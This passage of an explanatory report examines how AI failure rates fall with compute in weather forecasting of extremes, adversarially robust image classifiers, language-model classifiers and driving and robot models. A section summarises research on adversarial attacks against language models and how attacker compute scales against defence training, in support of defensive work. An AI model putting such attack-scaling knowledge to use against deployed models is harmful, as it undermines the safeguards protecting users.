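A reading counted as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many heat records in neighbouring places. The measure of error was the square root of the average squared error.

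Across all 2020 weather, the learned models beat HRES on wind, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. On record-breaking weather alone, HRES beat all of them at almost every lead time, with the largest gap in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each model's forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in its training data. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and HRES only slightly underestimated heat and wind records broken by large margins. The results for 2018 were similar.

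In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly.

### Two reasons to underestimate

One cause of the underestimates is that the models are trained to minimize squared error. Suppose there is a 60% chance that tomorrow's high is 38°C and a 40% chance that it is 42°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 39.6°C. If the local record is 40°C, a perfectly trained model won't predict a new record, even though there is a 40% chance of one.

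This effect alone makes errors grow with the size of the extreme. If temperatures and forecasts follow bell curves, and a correct average forecast accounts for a share r² of the variation in temperature, then on days that reach temperature y

average shortfall = (1 − r²) × (y − usual temperature)

With r² at 0.9 and a usual temperature of 25°C, the shortfall is 1°C on days that reach 35°C and 1.5°C on days that reach 40°C. A model that could not predict above an old record of 35°C would fall 5°C short on the 40°C days. Showing that error rises in a straight line with temperature is therefore not enough to establish a cap, because the steepness of the line also matters.

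The other cause is that training data don't determine what a network does beyond them. Many different networks fit the weaker storms equally well and disagree about stronger ones, and the training error gives no reason to prefer the right one. A physical equation doesn't change at the edge of a dataset. Away from the surface, for instance, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately obey

g·∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

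where V is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, Z the height at which the air has a given pressure, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The balance holds for a wind of 30 metres per second and for one of 90.

The withheld-storm experiment separates the two causes. Because all its networks used the same training objective, the objective's bias toward averages can explain only the mild underestimates they shared. The much larger underestimates by networks trained without strong storms come from the missing data.

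### What ensembles changed in 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested models that predict averages, while HRES is a single simulation of one way the weather might go. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that the comparison therefore confuses the type of forecast with its quality. Selecting days when a record was broken also favours a forecast that isn't pulled towards the average. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and also tested cases where HRES and a version of GraphCast both predicted a record. HRES still did better. The sample was much smaller, but the pull towards the average is a less convincing explanation there, because a correct average should do well on days selected by what was forecast.

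Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with a physical ensemble for heat over land in 2022. The training of both learned models rewards a realistic range of outcomes. The table also includes the physical ensemble after a simple statistical correction based on its past errors.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast |
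|---|---|---|
| Physical | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physical, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The physical ensemble predicted too few records, and the corrected ensemble predicted too many. WeatherNext 2 came close to the right number. On a score for probability forecasts made three days ahead, it beat the physical ensemble by 24% for records, about the same as its 23% lead for the hottest tenth of conditions.

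The learned models' lead depends partly on which weather data the forecasts are scored against. The table uses ECMWF's operational analyses, which the learned models had also trained on. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, most of the advantage disappeared, and at some times of day the physical ensemble scored better. The learned models did better again when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records still exceeded every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physical one. The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say that it doesn't rule out problems with extrapolation.

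The heat results are compatible with the cyclone experiment because the two studies mean different things by "unprecedented". The heat records were local, so a model could have learned from similar temperatures elsewhere. A temperature that breaks London's record, for example, is routine in Seville. Sun and colleagues' main test removed strong tropical cyclones in all regions from the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* calls learning from similar events elsewhere "translocation", and examines it for the rainfall that flooded Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast had predicted well.

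Cyclones remain harder for learned models to forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN still underestimated peak winds, which the physical ensemble forecast more accurately. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are common in the data, though rare paths can still be a problem. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physical models on paths overall but not on sudden turns.

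Another, simpler cause of weak forecast winds is that the grid in the usual training data is too coarse to capture a cyclone's peak winds, so even storms that did happen look milder than they were. Alet and colleagues added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, about 10 megabytes compared with 20 terabytes of weather data. The resulting model, WeatherNext Cyclones, forecast intensity better than a specialised American physical model. The improvement took a tiny amount of relevant data, but that data includes very strong storms, so the result isn't evidence that the model can extrapolate to storms stronger than any in its training.

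### What compute can do when the storms are missing

More training on the same 39 years of weather doesn't give a model any stronger storms to learn from. In a stable climate, the strongest storm in any n + 1 years is equally likely to fall in each of them, so the chance that next year's strongest storm beats those of the previous n years is 1/(n + 1), or 2.5% after 39 years. A network that failed on every storm stronger than any in its training data would fail in 2.5% of years on average, whatever its size. A warming climate makes some records more frequent than this.

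Cutting the failure rate from 2.5% to 0.25% would take about 400 years of weather data. That is too long to wait for observations, but a physical model can simulate those years. Failures then fall with simulation compute with a scaling exponent of 1, since each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many simulated years. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the simulation is right about storms no one has observed and that the network learns each kind from one example. The simulator's errors would also set a new lower limit on the failure rate.

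Better methods need fewer simulated years. Rare-event sampling repeatedly restarts simulations that are heading towards an extreme and drops the rest. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines this with a learned model that can estimate, with little compute, which runs are likely to reach an extreme. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, instead make small changes to the starting conditions of real hurricanes. They turned Fiona, which by their account had stayed over the Atlantic, into a storm with a path like Sandy's in 2012 and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other uses.

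Sun and colleagues are wary of making the missing storms with image-style generators, which haven't been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data.

Physical constraints may help less than expected. FourCastNet broke the wind balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre whether or not it had trained on strong storms, yet it forecast intensity far better when it had. Enforcing the balance might therefore not fix intensity forecasts for storms stronger than any in training. Hybrid models go further by keeping physical equations and learning only some parts. Roland Potthast of the German weather service says that combining both approaches seems the best way forward (Swissinfo, *Swiss study finds AI fails to predict extreme weather events*). Ruggieri (2026), in *Meteo, l'intelligenza artificiale sta riscrivendo la meteorologia*, lists hybrid designs among ECMWF's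 next steps. Sun and colleagues caution that hybrids still need testing on gray swans.

More compute at inference allows larger ensembles. WeatherNext Cyclones can produce 1,000 forecasts instead of the usual 50. If a model assigns an outcome a probability of 1 in 500, that outcome appears at least once in about 10% of 50-member ensembles and 86% of 1,000-member ones. A larger ensemble helps only if the model can produce the outcome at all. Among the thousands of forecasts from networks trained without strong cyclones, none reached the lowest pressures of the real storms, and the few that got down to 970 hPa did so because the simulation had become unstable.

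## Classifiers under worst-case perturbations

Someone can deliberately alter a photograph until a classifier gets it wrong, often with changes too small for people to notice. Studies of this weakness include some of the most direct attempts to measure how many failures more compute can remove.

### What worst-case accuracy measures

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's accuracy when each input is altered by the small change that is worst for that classifier. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture's colour values run from 0 to 255, and a change may move each value by at most 8. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) defines robust accuracy as the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Clean accuracy is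 accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Robust accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under random disturbances of the same size. If a classifier is right about a picture under every allowed change, it is also right when the change comes from a noisy camera sensor. The bound can be very loose, because a picture counts as a failure even if only one allowed change in a billion fools the classifier, and sensor noise would almost never produce that change. Measured robust accuracy can also be too high, because researchers can't try every change. They rely on automated searches, usually a standard set called AutoAttack, which may miss some harmful changes.

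The bound doesn't cover larger disturbances. Dimming a photograph by 10% lowers its brightest values by about 25, three times the allowed change, and snow on the road changes the image far more. Robust accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the taxi would drive in a northern winter. Training for robust accuracy doesn't reliably help with natural shifts either, as Taori and colleagues found with video frames.

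Failures under ordinary disturbances can fall much faster as models grow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) averaged the failure rates of image models over random changes, masked pictures and other alterations that don't target a particular model's weaknesses. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a failure rate 13.4 percentage points lower, and rates ranged from nearly 50% for small models to below 15% for the largest. This trend would reach zero failures at about 35 billion parameters, so it can't continue indefinitely. The models also differed in how they were trained, so size may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the drop is far steeper than any researchers have found for worst-case changes.

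### Why robust training takes nine times the compute

The standard defence is adversarial training. For each group of training pictures, the procedure first searches for changes that raise the model's loss, and then adjusts the model so that it classifies the altered pictures correctly. It looks for the parameters θ that minimize

average over pictures of [ max over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

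where x is a picture, y its label and δ the change. The changes that fool the model depend on its parameters, so the search has to start again every time the parameters change.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the extra operations in units of forward passes. In a forward pass, the model computes its answer for one picture. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, one for the answer and two to work out how to adjust the parameters. With a ten-round search, the step takes 21 for the search and six for the adjustment, a total of 27, which is nine times the ordinary amount.

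A factor of nine raises the compute needed for every robust model but doesn't change the scaling exponent or the floor. Two studies estimated both for CIFAR-10.

### The CIFAR-10 scaling laws of 2023 and 2024

The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted to know how much longer compute could drive such gains. They trained 320 models of different sizes, with different training lengths and search rounds, and some with a million extra computer-generated pictures. They then took the best model at each level of compute and fitted

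robust accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01

with an R² of 0.76. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that similar gains take "exponentially more computational resources" than in ordinary training.

Strictly, their curve is a power law, with compute growing as the 100th power of accuracy. The compute estimates are very uncertain because the published exponent, 0.01, is rounded. Raising accuracy from 60% to 66% takes about 14,000 times the compute at an exponent of 0.01, but 600 times at 0.015 and 190 million times at 0.005.

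The models also fell short of earlier results. Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92% with a recipe that had reportedly reached 63.58%, and their best model reached 60.14%. They found that scaling worked better with the extra images, so too little data may have flattened the curve.

Bartoldson and colleagues used far more data, generating up to 300 million different pictures. They fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

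loss = E + A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures and E the floor. E and B also depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real CIFAR-10 pictures. Lu's formula for combining the two exponents gives a compute exponent of about 0.12, so cutting the loss above the floor tenfold would take about 330 million times the compute.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss into robust accuracy by fitting a straight line, approximately accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss. The failure rate above its floor therefore has the same exponent as the loss, 0.12. The table shows what their fitted formulas imply if the developer splits compute optimally between model size and data.

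| Training compute (operations) | Robust accuracy, best generated pictures | Robust accuracy, hypothetical perfect pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 73% | 78% |
| 10^25 | 80% | 86% |
| 10^30 | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

These figures come from a quicker test than AutoAttack, and AutoAttack usually gives scores about one point lower. Most of the failures come from the floor, so with the best generated pictures, 10,000 times the compute lowers failures only from 27% to 20%. At 10^21 operations, switching to perfect pictures would help about as much as using 130 times the compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations even with unlimited data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

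The largest extrapolations are uncertain, since the study's best model used only slightly more than 10^21 operations. Within the range tested, the scaling laws were useful because they showed that the previous best model was too large for its amount of data. A model less than a third of that model's size did better with the same training compute.

### Clean and robust accuracy side by side

Bartoldson and colleagues report both kinds of accuracy for three of their models.

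| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust failures for each clean failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 million parameters | 93.11% | 71.59% | 4.1 |
| Trained only on generated pictures | 93.27% | 71.70% | 4.2 |
| 366 million parameters, 500 million training examples | 93.68% | 73.71% | 4.2 |

From the first model to the third, clean failures fell by 8% and robust failures by 7%. If robust failures have no floor, k is about 0.9, which would mean that they fall almost as fast as clean failures. But the accuracies are so close together that a small measurement error would change k considerably, and a 10% floor would raise k to 1.4.

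When nobody is tampering with the pictures, a robust model is less reliable than the best ordinary classifiers. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, those classifiers get nearly 100% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, while their own most robust model gets more than 6% wrong.

The score of 73.71% set a record in 2024, beating the previous best of 71.07%. Later models may have passed it, but *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, October 2025) still described robustness on CIFAR-10 as an unsolved problem.

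### Pictures that no longer show their class

Ignatov's simulations showed that a fitted floor is weak evidence on its own. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that a more flexible formula gave a limit of about 87% with perfect pictures, instead of 90%. They therefore looked for a cause of the limit.

Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test pictures. Three members of the research team classified those 2,629 and got about 64% right on average. If people got all the other pictures right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the fitted limit.

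Using these answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong class. A picture of a horse that now looks like a dog is still labeled "horse", so the answer "dog" counts as a mistake. This part of the floor comes from wrong labels, so a better test could remove it, but more compute can't.

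The match between human performance and the fitted limit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study tested only three colleagues, on pictures that the searches had altered to fool the model rather than people. The 727 pictures also make up only 7.3% of the test, so they can't fully explain a 10% floor. Still, the study gives good reason to think that 100% is out of reach on this test.

Removing those pictures raises the model's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Most of the gap remains, so faulty labels don't explain most of the model's failures.

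### How many parameters smooth fitting takes

There is also a theoretical reason why robust models might have to be large. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) consider a model with p parameters that learns from n examples, each described by d numbers. The model's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit change in the input, so a low constant limits the effect of a small alteration. They prove that any model that fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels allows must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p). Fitting the examples generally takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d. The theorem assumes that the model depends smoothly on parameters of limited size, that the labels contain some noise, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry or are a mixture of several groups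 that do. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function has nearly the same value on most of the inputs. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that good robust models for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust models of the time, but they call this estimate speculative.

The theorem gives a minimum model size, but a model that large can still be fragile. If training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, smooth fitting takes about d times as much compute as mere fitting, however many examples there are, so the exponent of compute growth stays the same. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker bound of √(n/p) for neural networks without assuming isoperimetry. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a later extension to common measures of classification error.

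### Attack and defence compute in language models

A model's failure rate under attack also depends on how much compute the attacker spends. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured this for language models trained on classification tasks such as spam detection. They adversarially trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and compared, for different model sizes, the compute spent on this training with the compute an attacker would need to succeed 2% of the time.

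At every size studied, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep the same success rate. For illustration, if the attack compute needed grew as the square root of defence compute, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

However, the curves shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. No model in the study was large enough to reach that point, so this prediction is an extrapolation. Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust.

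Howe and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more compute to reach the same robustness. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their data for eight model sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters. On the spam task, the defence compute needed to keep attack success at or below 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78).

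A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times the defence compute. Its original training had taken ten times the compute, so defence fell as a share of the total, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

This is encouraging for developers of larger models, but it comes from a single-author preprint. The training recipe also changed with model size, which Canale thinks probably made the exponent too low. The exponent describes how much compute different models need to reach the same target, so it doesn't measure how much one model would need to go from 10% attack success to 1%.

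### When inference compute helps

Extra inference compute can be used to make several attempts at an answer or to reason longer in a single attempt. McDonald and colleagues describe earlier work in which longer reasoning made a model more resistant to many kinds of text attack. Longer reasoning helped much less with altered images, where the attack success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

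McDonald and colleagues suspected that a model must already be fairly robust before extra inference compute can help. They tested this on models that answer questions about images, starting with three that had received different amounts of adversarial training. An instruction to resist the attack made the most robust model much harder to fool. It made little difference to the moderately robust model and made the one without adversarial training easier to fool.

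They found the same pattern with a larger model that reasons before it answers. Longer reasoning added little robustness until they gave the part that processes images some adversarial training. They attribute this to the model needing to interpret an altered image reasonably well before it can follow an instruction about it. Images with smaller alterations are easier to interpret, and on those images inference compute began to help the less robust models too.

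The study covers only six models, but its results suggest that inference compute can't replace adversarial training. A developer would have to spend compute on some adversarial training first, and then on the extra reasoning every time someone uses the model.

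## Driving and robot models: failures as training grows

When a self-driving taxi steers slightly too far, it sees the road from a new position, whereas an image classifier's mistake doesn't affect the next picture. If the taxi learned from recordings of good drivers, it has few examples of recovering from bad positions, so one small error can make another more likely. Researchers therefore distinguish open-loop tests, which compare a model's predictions with a recording, from closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what it sees next.

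*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, measures how both kinds of result change with training compute.

### Predicting traffic like text

Their models work much like language models, with small movements in place of words. Each model receives five seconds of history, made up of the road layout, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of nearby road users. It then predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. To do this, it picks a movement for each road user, adds those movements to the history and picks again. The loss is the same as for language models, applied to the next movement.

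The data came from safety drivers steering by hand for 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. An event that happens once in a million miles would appear about five or six times. Baniodeh and colleagues cut the recordings into 541 million training examples of 16 seconds each, but consecutive examples start only 1.5 seconds apart and mostly overlap, so the number of examples makes the dataset look more varied than it is.

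They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets spanning a little over a factor of 100. A larger model needs more operations per example, so on a fixed budget it gets through fewer examples. At each budget, the loss was lowest at some intermediate size, which the researchers found by fitting a parabola. To describe the effects of size and data, they use the same form of curve that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted for robust image classifiers:

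L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with N parameters, D examples and a floor of E.

The best model size grew as C^0.63 (±0.08) and the best number of examples as C^0.44 (±0.06), where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres. A small model is useful in a car because the onboard computer has to react quickly.

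The best split also determines the ratio of α to β. At that split, as compute grows, the model-size and data terms in the loss shrink at the same rate, so 0.63α equals 0.44β and α is about 0.7 times β. But the split doesn't determine how fast the loss falls, so a company can know exactly how to divide its compute budget without knowing how much improvement the budget will bring. With β at 0.3, the part of the loss above the floor would fall as C^(−0.13), and cutting it tenfold would take about 40 million times the compute. With β at 0.6, the same cut would take about 6,000 times the compute, with the same best split.

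### What the floor consists of

The best losses at the seven budgets curved away from a pure power law on a chart with logarithmic axes. A power law with a floor fitted them significantly better.

Some of this floor may come from truly unpredictable behavior, like that of the driver in a waiting van. But the researchers' leading explanations are the limited data, the overlap between examples and the simple inputs. For example, the inputs they list for each vehicle don't include whether its indicator is flashing, so even a huge model couldn't use that to predict a lane change. Richer inputs could supply this information.

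Waymo makes a similar case for its choice of sensors in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Its cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance using laser light. Radar can track a vehicle through heavy rain or fog that blocks a camera's view.

### Thirty seconds in a simulator

For the closed-loop test, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained each model further to plan for one car along a given route. This extra training used the same amount of compute for every model, at most a thousandth of what its main training had used. Each model then drove a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed recordings, and some followed learned behaviour and could react to the car.

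The car made a new decision every tenth of a second, or 300 per scenario. For each decision, the model generated 128 possible paths. The system chose one close to the others, with a bonus for progress along the route, and the car followed it until the next decision. The researchers adjusted the bonus for each model so that all of them drove about equally assertively.

A scenario counted as a failure if the car did any of the following:

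- It got much further along the route than the human driver had.
- It got much less far than the human driver had.
- It caused a collision.

The number of failures fell as training compute grew, and the researchers fitted a power law with a floor to the decline. This result wasn't guaranteed, because a model with excellent predictions could still drive badly. If each of 300 decisions had an independent 0.1% chance of spoiling the scenario, 26% of scenarios would fail. Several earlier studies had found that open-loop scores predicted closed-loop driving poorly. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models with different designs and training methods, whereas theirs kept the design fixed and changed the scale.

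However, two of the three ways to fail have little to do with safety. A car that waits for a pedestrian may fail for making too little progress if the human driver didn't wait, even if waiting was safer. Suppose a model fails 100 scenarios, 45 by going too far, 45 by not going far enough and 10 by crashing. If a larger model halves the first two numbers but crashes just as often, total failures drop to 55. The measure reflects how closely a model drives like a person, so it can fall without crashes becoming rarer. The researchers also picked scenarios for being interesting and diverse, so the share that fail isn't a failure rate per trip or per mile.

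*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a measure closer to reliability, the mean distance a car travels between failures in an NVIDIA simulator. Ten times the distance means a tenth of the failures per mile, which adds one nine of reliability. End-to-end models use one network to turn sensor data into a planned path, whereas the Waymo study's models start from a list of road users that another system has already detected.

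### How much compute a nine would take

Baniodeh and colleagues warn that they tested too narrow a range of compute to establish that driving results follow a power law. For the open-loop distance errors, a parabola fitted the observed points better than a power law did. In a blog post about the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo made the bolder claim that developers can begin to "know with certainty" that improving and enlarging data and models will improve performance. The researchers' caution in the technical report is more convincing, especially about driving outside a simulator.

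Without a floor, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts failures tenfold, or by one nine, if the exponent b is 0.5, but removes only 37% of them if b is 0.1. A study that varies compute by a factor of about 100 can therefore observe a whole nine only if b is at least about 0.5.

The compute needed is even harder to estimate if there is a floor, meaning a number of failures that remain however much compute is used. In an invented example, a simulated car fails 100 scenarios at the smallest compute budget and 60 with 100 times as much. Those results fit a shallow power law with no floor, but they also fit a much steeper one with a floor of 50.

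| Compute | Failures with no floor, b = 0.11 | Failures with a floor of 50, b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 77 | 72 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 52 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | 50 |

In the middle of the measured range, the curves differ by five failures, and a count of about 75 can easily vary by more than that by chance. Yet the first curve reaches 10 failures with about a billion times the original compute, while the second never gets below 50. An engineer whose system follows the first curve should save up for more compute, while one whose system follows the second should look for better sensors or different data.

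### Sampling more possible futures

Using more compute at inference can make up for some of the difference between small and large models. Baniodeh and colleagues had three models of different sizes sample between 8 and 1,024 possible futures for each situation, then grouped these into six representative ones. With more samples, the closest predicted path was more accurate and the predictions covered a wider range of manoeuvres. A smaller model could compete with a larger one if it took enough samples. Beyond some point, though, further samples helped less, and running a larger model with fewer samples gave better results for the same compute.

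Driving may improve less than these scores do. The scores depend only on whichever of the six futures is closest to what happened, but a car has to follow a single path before it knows which future was right. More samples help the car only if they also improve its choice of path. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest varying the amount of compute with the difficulty of the situation, which makes sense because a car on an empty road is unlikely to need 1,024 futures.

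Distillation, another way around the limits of an onboard computer, trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo reports that this gives the students much better scaling laws. A developer can then train the teacher once with a large amount of compute and run only the student in each car.

### Imitation compared with practice

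In Waymo's study, the main training consisted entirely of imitating recorded road users. Recordings of careful drivers rarely show a car getting into a bad position and recovering. With reinforcement learning, a model trains in a simulator, where its own mistakes put it in bad positions and it can learn to get out of them.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained imitation and reinforcement-learning models on growing numbers of nine-second traffic scenes released by Waymo. The imitation model failed less often with more scenes, but the improvement levelled off after about 20,000. The reinforcement-learning model trained on at most 10,000 scenes, yet it collided and left the road much less often and covered 99% of the distance to its goals.

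Twenty thousand scenes amount to at most 50 hours of driving, about one nine-thousandth of the data in Baniodeh and colleagues' study, so imitation learning in general is unlikely to stop improving at that point. The model's size, its training method or the kind of scene may explain the plateau. Jeon and colleagues had to leave out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses because their simulator couldn't handle them, which cut more than 400,000 scenes to about 90,000. The comparison also somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because that model was both trained and tested in simulation, although the test scenes were new to it.

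Even so, the result is relevant to compute because a simulator can turn more of it into more practice on the same scenes, while imitation gets a fixed amount of experience from each recording. The simulator's realism then becomes the limit. A model could do very well in this test and still be useless in a city if it never practised at a traffic light.

Jeon and colleagues also examined the models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained probes to predict which square another vehicle would be in one to four seconds later. If a probe predicts better from the internal values than from the raw input, the network has computed something about where the vehicle is going.

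For the imitation model, this advantage stopped growing at about 10,000 scenes. More data improved accuracy most for vehicles that were going straight or whose movement fitted no category, and much less for vehicles that were turning or reversing. With more data, the models learned to ignore distant cars, but they still had trouble identifying the dangerous ones. In near-collisions, information about the critical vehicle appeared too late.

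When the researchers removed surrounding vehicles at random, the models drove worse, although an emptier road should be easier. The models had apparently come to rely on other cars in ways that don't help them drive, much as an image classifier may rely on grass to recognise a cow. When the researchers corrected the models' internal predictions of where other vehicles would go, the internal plan read out by the probe moved towards a safer path. Better prediction would therefore probably help, although this change was in the plan and not in an actual drive.

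These results resemble a k below 1, with slower progress on unusual cases than on ordinary ones, although Jeon and colleagues didn't fit a value for k. The results also show that a model's average driving score can rise while its handling of the most dangerous moments lags.

### World models

A world model predicts how a car's or robot's surroundings will change, often taking its actions into account. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of prediction to get more training from each recording. They started with vision-language-action models, which build on large networks already trained on images and text and turn camera images into driving actions. Such a model receives a whole image at each moment, but it learns from only a few numbers describing the car's correct path. The researchers trained it to predict images as well, so each moment of driving provides far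 more data to check its predictions against.

They trained on up to 70 million video frames from more than a million clips and report that the benefit of predicting images grew with the data. If the benefit keeps growing by a constant factor each time the data grows tenfold, the scaling exponent has improved. That would be more valuable than a one-time gain such as that from rebalancing images of rare concepts.

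However, the evidence for nines of reliability is thin because the large-scale test had only 100 scenarios, although the researchers chose difficult ones. Even a perfect score would do little to distinguish a model that succeeds 99% of the time on such scenarios from one that succeeds 99.9% of the time, because the first has a 37% chance of passing all 100 and the second has a 90% chance.

Li and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods can reverse as data grows. A more complex method for producing the car's path often did better on small datasets, but a simpler one, which generates the path one token at a time, did better on the largest. A team that chose its method in a small experiment could have picked the one that improves less with more data.

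World models for robots show signs of a floor. *RoboJEPA* (October 2026) tests models that predict how a robot's actions will change an internal description of the scene, without generating images. It compares four scaling curves by how well they predict results not used to fit them. The best was a power law whose exponent changes with compute. Its prediction error was about a third of the standard power law's on DROID, a set of recordings of real robot arms, and somewhat over a third on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen.

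If the exponent shrinks as compute grows, each tenfold cut in error takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, and the usual formula of 10^(1/b) underestimates the compute needed. The best two curves have nearly the same floor, about 0.2 on DROID and 0.17 on RoboCasa, and the models were already close to it. Ignatov's simulations give reason for caution about any one fitted floor, and the two curves aren't independent evidence because they were fitted to the same measurements. *RoboJEPA* also ties the saturation to the current training and data budget, so different data might lower the floor. The error measures how well the model predicts a scene, and a robot may complete a task despite a slightly wrong prediction or fail despite a good one.

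### How many demonstrations a robot needs

Robots that handle objects often learn from demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot through a task. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) finds that error falls as a power law in the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.276 across 131 earlier data-scaling studies. At that exponent, halving failures takes 12 times the data, and adding a nine of reliability, which means cutting failures tenfold, takes about 4,200 times. The 95% interval for the average exponent is 0.236 to 0.317, so a nine could take between about 1,400 and 17,000 times the data.

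Suppose a robot drops a cup on 20% of attempts after 1,000 demonstrations, and that its failure rate would keep falling toward zero with more demonstrations. Lowering it to 2% would take about 4.2 million demonstrations. At a minute each, that's 70,000 hours, or about 35 years of full-time work for one person. A company could hire 100 people to do it in a few months. But no company could pay for the nearly 150,000 years of full-time work needed to lower the failure rate to 0.2%.

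Compute rises faster than data if the model has to grow too. If failures also fell with model size at an exponent of 0.276, Lu's formula would give a compute exponent of 0.138, and each additional nine of reliability would take about 18 million times as much compute.

The average exponent can be a poor guide to a particular task, because the data needed for each extra nine of reliability rises steeply as the exponent falls. If one task has an exponent of 0.4 and another 0.15, their average is 0.275, close to the published figure. Each extra nine takes about 320 times the data on the first task and 4.6 million times on the second. A general-purpose household robot has to do both kinds of task, so the difficult ones would account for most of the data it needs.

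### Variety and volume

These calculations assume that new demonstrations resemble the old ones. A developer can also choose where to collect them, and a simple statistical model shows why that matters. Suppose the best way to grip a cup varies from home to home, and that individual demonstrations vary within each home. With R homes and n demonstrations in each, the variance of the estimated average grip is

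variance = v_home/R + v_demo/(R × n)

where v_home is the variance between homes and v_demo the variance between demonstrations in the same home. More demonstrations in the same homes reduce only the second term.

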